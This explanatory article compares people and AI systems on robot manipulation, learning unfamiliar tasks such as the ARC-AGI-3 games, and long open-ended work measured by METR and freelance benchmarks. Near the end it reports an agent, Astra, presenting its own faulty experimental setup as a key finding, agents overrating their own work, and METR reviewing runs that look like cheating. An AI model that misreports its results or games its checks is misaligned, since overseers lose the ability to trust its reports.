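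The choice of tasks also makes the robot's body look more capable than it is. Developers mostly train robots on jobs that operators can demonstrate, so the comparison seldom includes jobs the machine can't do. Finding the key in the pocket is probably one of those jobs. Ai and colleagues' robots have two-fingered grippers that open and close like pliers. An operator who steered one into a pocket would see only the outside of the cloth and feel nothing, so I doubt she would find the key. For work like that, robots need better touch sensors and more delicate fingers before a better program can help.

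### Better programs for the same robot

Some experiments use the same robot and change only the program. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares three systems on five of the BEHAVIOR tasks, from the same 100 starting scenes. π0.5 on its own succeeded 7 times, the rival design Harness VLA 14 times, and the paper's new design 37 times. The new design's movement policies were trained only on the contest's data, so more demonstrations can't explain the gain.

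Recovery from mistakes has improved in the same way. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a real robot prepares pour-over coffee, a task that takes about four minutes and includes seating a paper filter. When the policy failed at one of the filter steps and tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials. At another step, it succeeded in 8. A robot tends to repeat a movement when the scene looks much the same, so the team added a small network, called an adapter, that changes the next attempt based on what the robot has just tried. Successes rose to 94 and 82 with the same arm and main policy. The adapter did need training, so data as well as design contributed to the improvement.

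A general-purpose model can control a robot without any robot training. *RoboHarness* (2026) gives the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next software tools for marking points in an image, tracking them and moving the robot's arm. A person wrote a prompt for each task. The model scored 0.87 at picking up trash, compared with 0.67 for the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, but 0.40 at switching on a radio, compared with the winner's 0.60. Each of the model's scores is an average of only five attempts.

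He and colleagues also calculated how well their system would have done if they had always known which version to use. They took the best result any version had achieved on each starting scene, which raised full success from 41% to 79.5%. Some of that gain is luck, since a system that tries often enough will sometimes succeed by accident. Still, on about four scenes out of five, some version had done the whole job with this robot body and this kind of computer.

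### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the main shortage is training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, compares the data behind large vision-language models with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the former. He takes the figure from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and gives no working, but it is easy to get close to it for text alone. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, and

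11 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 44 billion minutes, or about 84,000 years.

Training robots requires video paired with the exact motor commands that produced the movement, and the internet has almost none of that. In 2025 the largest reported collection held about one year of this data, which many operators had gathered in under a year. Goldberg says that at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's.

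The second half of this calculation is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that nobody will collect data any faster. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year, or more than 11 years' worth. That rate alone would cut the wait for 100,000 years of data to about 9,000 years. If the amount collected then doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in about 13 years. A hundred thousand robots working day and night would collect that much in one year.

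Robots also may not need as much data as language models. The 100,000 years is how long a person would take to read a language model's training data, whereas small children learn to handle objects in a few years. A VLA starts from a model already trained on text and pictures, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a kettle is.

Simulation is one of three ways researchers hope to close the gap. It can produce motor commands and matching video in any quantity. Goldberg accepts that this works for flying and walking but considers it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with the microscopic surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This is also a reason not to treat the BEHAVIOR results as success rates for real homes.

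A second hope is to train robots on video. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding things, but he doubts that anyone will soon be able to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Developers have partly avoided this problem by training models that don't need those movements. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which He and colleagues used, learns to predict both what a video will show next and what the robot should do. They cite an experiment with a similar model, Fast-WAM, in which leaving out the video training hurt performance more than stopping the trained model from generating future frames. Video can therefore teach a policy something useful about how objects behave, even if it never provides data on the forces involved.

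The third is to let robots collect data while they work. In *π\*0.6*, the robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Actions that bring success closer than expected are labeled "positive", and the policy trains on all the actions and their labels. Afterwards the developers prompt it for positive actions only. For the hardest laundry and for making espresso, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour.

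Goldberg also favours collecting data from working robots, but he argues that nobody can build a fleet of general-purpose robots without the data that fleet would supply. He proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering, such as geometry and motion planning, wherever learned models aren't yet reliable. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels. Its success supports his argument, but he has a commercial interest in the approach, and parcel sorting covers only a small part of what hands do.

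The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the number of hours. Ai and colleagues trained one copy of their model without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse at new tasks, while the second remained strong. In another experiment, adding sloppy laundry demonstrations could make a model worse, but when each recording was labeled for speed and quality, more data kept helping. Measuring the data gap in years accounts for neither effect, and the second depends on the training method, since a better one made the same recordings useful.

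### Walking and driving

Moravec ranked walking with hand-eye coordination among the hardest human abilities for machines to match, but walking has proved easier. Robot dogs walk down stairs and do backflips. A walking robot usually makes contact only between its feet and the ground, so simulators can model the contact well enough to train it.

Driving avoids contact altogether, and recordings of it are plentiful, since any car with the right equipment can store its camera footage and its driver's steering. Waymo operates robot taxis in several American cities, although Goldberg notes that staff help remotely when a car meets an unfamiliar situation. If handling objects were hard mainly because bodily skills need so many computing operations, it would be surprising for robots to acquire these other bodily skills so much sooner on the same generation of chips.

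### How much of it is computing power?

Physical Intelligence's model doesn't use all of its available computing power while the robot works. Even in its slowest configuration, it computes for 127 milliseconds and the robot then moves for at least 300 milliseconds, so the main model leaves its H100 idle more than half the time. A reflex that tightens the grip when an object slips would need very little computation, but it would need a sensor that detects the slip.

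A larger model might still choose better movements, and some evidence suggests it would. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the ninth-placed BEHAVIOR entry, whose developers gave 14 of the hardest tasks to GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 0.64 on them, while the developers' trained policy scored 0.11. Another team, cited by He and colleagues, used Astra for all 100 tasks and completed 37% with one attempt at each. But preparing and carrying out a task took over 400 minutes on average, while a person steering the robot needs six. A simulation can pause while the model computes, but food on a real stove would burn during the delay. Faster computers would therefore directly help this approach.

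Another approach is to use a small, fast program trained on these chores. A system of this kind, built by He and colleagues, did about as well as one of the most capable models in the world, completing 41% of the tasks while updating its plan more than twice a second. Its main model has 16 billion parameters, and the system needs 56 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a single H100.

A shortage of computing power is more plausible in training. He and colleagues say that their computing budget limited them and that longer training would probably have improved their results. They used about 13,500 processor-hours, not counting the earlier training of Cosmos 3. If those processors were comparable to H100s, Colossus 2 could do the same amount of work in about 35 seconds. Enough hardware therefore exists to train for much longer than their team did, but with only 200 demonstrations of each task,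 repeating them must eventually stop helping.

A robot that has to carry its own computer can use less computing power, because the computer drains the robot's battery. A two-kilowatt-hour battery would run an H100 for less than three hours, even if the motors used no power. But in a house or a factory, the computer can be in another room and send commands to the robot by radio.

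## How do people and machines compare at learning something new?

People can learn from a few examples, remember what they learned, and figure out an unfamiliar situation by trying things. A new waiter can use the till after watching a colleague use it twice, and he can still use it a month later. When the coffee machine stops and shows a light he has never seen, he tries a few buttons, notices which one changes the light, and works out that the water tank is empty.

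By late 2026, the best language models could work out small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But they were trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, and they retained almost nothing from one task to the next.

### What a finished model can still learn

Companies normally stop changing a language model's parameters when they release it. From then on, it can learn only within its context, which is the text it processes each time it produces a token. The context includes the user's instructions and the conversation so far. If someone explains the rules of a card game she has just invented, the model can play because her explanation stays in the context. But the parameters don't change, so the model retains nothing about the game once the software clears the context.

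An external memory partly solves this. The software around the model saves notes in a file and copies the relevant ones into the context next time. Notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next written advice, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good it was.

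### The gap in experience

The number of words children hear varies a lot between families. At 25,000 a day, a child of ten has heard

25,000 words × 365 days × 10 years ≈ 90 million words.

The table compares this with the 11 trillion words used to train Meta's Llama 3. The figure for games is based on a master who plays ten a day for 20 years, which is a high estimate, since a serious game can take hours.

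| Learner | Experience | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Child of ten | 90 million words | |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion words | 120,000 times |
| Chess or Go master | 73,000 games | |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games of Go | 67 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million games of Go | 400 times |
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | 600 times |

These ratios somewhat overstate the gap. Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and Portuguese, and AlphaZero had no human games to study, while human masters learn from earlier masters.

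A program can also make up for limited experience with extra computation. EfficientZero, a program that researchers at Tsinghua University published in 2021, played each of 26 Atari video games for the equivalent of two hours. On the median game, it scored 109% of what a human tester scored. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed about 500 times as much play to do about as well. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen next in a game and used those predictions to plan ahead. This took much more arithmetic for each second of play, which faster hardware helps with.

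### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much language a program can learn from as few words as a child hears. Its main tracks limit training to 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Teams may go through the text up to ten times. The rules don't limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, but a typical entry needs little. Training a network with 100 million parameters on the larger set takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a gaming card at full speed could do in under three hours.

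Many of the tests are about grammar. BLiMP, for instance, tests whether a model gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks". The organisers reported that the best entries in the first contest outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Much of English grammar therefore doesn't take trillions of words to learn. Everyday knowledge is harder to learn from so little text, and in 2024 many entries did barely better than chance on a test of it.

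Better methods and more computation have helped. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. AMLM, which won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025, filled in hidden words and changed which ones it hid as training went on. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more FLOP tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was fixed. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

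The training text isn't quite what a child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first contest's text was "developmentally plausible", and the rest came from other high-quality collections. Children also get much more than words. They see, hear and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask for a biscuit and find out whether the request worked. LeCun has argued that this makes the child's supply of data larger than the model's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, that comes to

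16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes,

while Llama 3's training text takes up about 60. Most of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

Adding visual input to language training has had mixed results. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text and pictures beat the organisers' baseline models. That year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child sometimes wore. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a small part of one child's experience is enough for a network to start matching words with things, but far from enough for it to learn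 conversation.

Children also inherit a brain that is ready to learn language, even though the genome is too small to hold much of the language itself. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes a related objection to BabyLM as a model of how people process language. With so little text, the network's design and training method largely determine what it learns, and nobody has shown that these resemble what a child is born with. The objection matters less to engineers, who want a network whose design makes it learn quickly.

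### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out an unfamiliar situation by acting in it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the test, it consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes give no advantage. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

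The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

score for a level = (actions a typical successful person takes ÷ actions the player takes)².

If that person takes 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a program can score slightly over 100% on one level to make up for a lower score on another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, however much computation comes before them.

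ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, though this doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all. It tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the public games, all ten players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful.

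The "typical successful person" in the formula is the median among those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. An average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to compare commercial models. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. The same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

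OpenAI had found in July that the harness mattered a lot. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 40 screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

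OpenAI replaced this with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material when the context fills up. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

Astra gained even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results in two setups. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" used OpenAI's two features. The table gives some of the results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

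| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The fair comparison is therefore between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

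ARC Prize also distrusted harnesses for another reason: a harness built around particular games can contain its designers' understanding of them, which makes a high score weak evidence of the model's own ability. In early tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

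This objection is weaker against the adapter, because its features are general, available to any developer, and contain no hints about the games. The adapter also brings the model's test conditions closer to those of ARC Prize's human testers, who could remember their plans from one keypress to the next. So 62.7% is the right figure for ranking models, but 99.9% is better evidence of what existing machines can do. Astra's parameters were the same in both runs. The 37-point difference came from software that discarded useful information, and making up for it with faster chips would have been expensive.

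Even with both memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so most of the difference between it and Astra must come from the models themselves. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that difference came from more training compute and how much from better methods.

Other companies had caught up by late November, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, close to its result with the adapter, so these scores are probably not comparable with 62.7% either. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8%, though it solved 94.5% of the original ARC puzzles.

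### What the games leave out

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It now says that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

Part of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on puzzles of the same type, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 statistically tied with Kimi K3, a rival company's model, and Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. If companies did train for the format, the games were more familiar to the models than to the people ARC Prize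 recruited from the general public.

The games are also much simpler than the real world. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed by the compact notes in which Astra recorded where things were and how they interacted. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

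Computing power matters more when cost is taken into account. Astra cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

People and models also seem to learn the games somewhat differently. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while they played the public games. They compared 144 successful playthroughs with published records of language models in several harnesses. Both groups tested hypotheses and used analogies, such as comparing an object to a pipe in *Super Mario*. People more often explored without a hypothesis. They also more often settled for a rough description of a rule, doing so in 50% of the human playthroughs, compared with 14% of the successful model runs. For example, one player said that an enemy was following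 her path, while a model listed the five rows on another enemy's patrol and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

The models may have been precise partly because they received the screen as numbers and some of the harnesses had them write exact rules. Someone talking while she plays has little reason to recite coordinates, and people can still win with rough rules.

### Keeping what was learned

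A model that finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game has learned the game's rules only in its context. To make that knowledge permanent, developers have to change the model's parameters, which can destroy older knowledge. Psychologists described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many different things. Training changes them in whatever direction reduces errors on the new examples, and nothing in the calculation protects what the network learned earlier.

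Training a language model on new facts can make it forget much of what it knew. In a 2025 experiment at Meta, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, which changes all the parameters, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Lin's group also tried giving the model a large table of memory slots and changing only the slots used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method, the model learned just as many new facts, and its old score fell by only 11%.

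The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar, storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and gradually transferring them to the cortex, partly during sleep. Replay works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. A method DeepMind published in 2017 estimates how much each parameter matters to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change.

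Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that models forget less when they learn a new task by trial and error than when they copy examples, even if they end up equally good at it. A model learning by trial and error trains on its own answers, so its behaviour changes less. This requires a way to score the answers, but in January 2026 Shenfeld's group proposed a method that needs only demonstrations. One copy of the model sees a demonstration in its context and guides the training of a second copy that doesn't, so the knowledge becomes permanent. The second copy learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

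Models can also write their own training material. In SEAL, another MIT project from 2025, a language model reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on them. Training on the passage alone let the model answer 33.5% of questions about it from memory, and training on what it had written raised this to 47%. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Google's *Nested Learning*, also from 2025, proposes networks in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite old information.

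Most of these experiments cover a handful of tasks or a few thousand facts, whereas people keep learning for decades. It would also be expensive to let each user's copy learn different things, because companies would lose much of the saving from serving many users at once.

### A better algorithm, or more of the same?

Byrnes thinks that brains use a learning algorithm that today's models lack. He points out that people invented language, mathematics and industry over many generations without anyone to copy, and he doubts that a model with fixed parameters could do the same, however long its context. LeCun also argues for a different method, in which a machine learns to predict what will happen in the world, including the effects of its own actions. It would predict the important features of a scene instead of every pixel.

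LeCun's approach has produced working programs, but they don't yet learn as quickly as children. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025, first trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings before it could plan a robot arm's movements in unfamiliar laboratories.

The opposing view is that larger models, longer contexts and better memory tools will be enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that models may not need to keep changing their parameters to do most jobs, since they can read in minutes what takes a person weeks. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view. In March, its designers wrote that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach for machines. Six months later, a language model with fixed parameters and general-purpose memory features beat the human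 baseline on nearly every level. But each game takes most people less than half an hour, so the results don't show whether a model could keep learning over years of work.

For longer periods, contexts become expensive. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, these take up about 330 kilobytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the words a child hears in a month, would need

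1,000,000 tokens × 330 kilobytes = 330 gigabytes,

more than four H100s can hold. Ten years of words would need about 40 terabytes, or two racks of GB300s, although the text itself would fit on a cheap memory stick. Newer designs store much less per token, but the chip still has to fetch a great deal of data for every word it produces. OpenAI also notes that a fuller context can slightly impair a model's performance.

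Compaction avoids most of that overhead by keeping a summary, but it works only if the summary includes what turns out to matter later. That is fairly easy in a puzzle game, where a few rules explain everything on the screen. A waiter would find it much harder to write down everything he has learned from a year in the same café.

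## How do people and machines compare on long, open-ended work?

Most people finish a puzzle game in under half an hour, but a freelancer may spend a week on an animated advertisement and a researcher may spend months on a paper. In such work, each step depends on earlier ones, and often nobody can say in advance exactly what a good result would look like. AI agents are models connected to software that lets them use a computer and work through many steps by themselves. By early 2026, the best agents could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. By that summer, the best agent produced acceptable results on about one in six freelance projects.

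### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timings.
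2. An agent tries each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

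The two horizons can be far apart. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points put k at about 0.6. From the formula alone, the 95% horizon would then be about 2 minutes and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

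Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a measure that requires only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. Reliability matters most when nobody checks the work. A programmer who can test an agent's code in a minute loses little when half the attempts fail.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures up to Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

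| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and that the estimates of how long they take people are often guesses. If GPT-5's horizon was 3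 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with the horizon doubling every six weeks or every seven months.

Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the easier range, so the gains since then are more impressive.

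In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

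### One mistake in a hundred steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose the task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and changing the code. If the agent in the example repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake unrepaired, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The length of task it completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Better repair can therefore greatly lengthen an agent's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly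 to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes.

Random slips don't explain most failures, though. If they did, an agent's 50% horizon would be about 3 times its 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was 11 times. METR also found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been like a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's failures must have been on tasks it never solved, which suggests that those tasks contained something it couldn't do.

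METR's tasks are also more forgiving than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: software scores every answer, no other agents are involved, resources seldom run short, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An agent can rewrite a faulty program, whereas some mistakes in real work can't be undone, such as an error in an email that a client has already read.

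### Work that clients paid for

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already completed for money, including floor plans, 3D models, videos, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

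When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, over the next eight months, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% (38 projects). These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may do better by now.

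Models with longer time horizons on METR's tasks have broadly done better on freelance projects too, so Witkin goes too far in concluding from the tasks' weaknesses that horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. But we can't tell from an agent's horizon which projects it can complete. In the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

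Early agents most often failed because their work looked amateurish (46% of failures) or incomplete (36%). Some also produced corrupt files, or drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. One later project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

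OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had needed human intervention.

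Success falls more slowly with task length than it would if agents made random mistakes at a steady rate. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%, but OpenAI reports 35%. The type of work matters more than length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

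In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's figures greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. OpenAI's agents fell just short of a 50% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR had put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February. Some of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI employee who knows the code would probably need fewer hours for the same work. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since METR also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a set of tests.

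Agents can also get most of a job right and still produce work that isn't ready to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

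The pattern is similar when agents write research papers. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the agents' papers.

### Judgement, self-criticism and local knowledge

Deciding what is worth doing seems to be one of the hardest parts of research for an agent. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Automatic checking, which has helped so much in mathematics and coding, is difficult to apply here because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, and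 people may still disagree.

Agents also fail to notice when an approach has gone wrong. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. More running time doesn't fix an error like this if the agent never checks its setup, and the agent will waste the extra time if it plans further experiments around the false finding.

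The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and requests changes until it approves the work or the money runs out. This usually improved the result.

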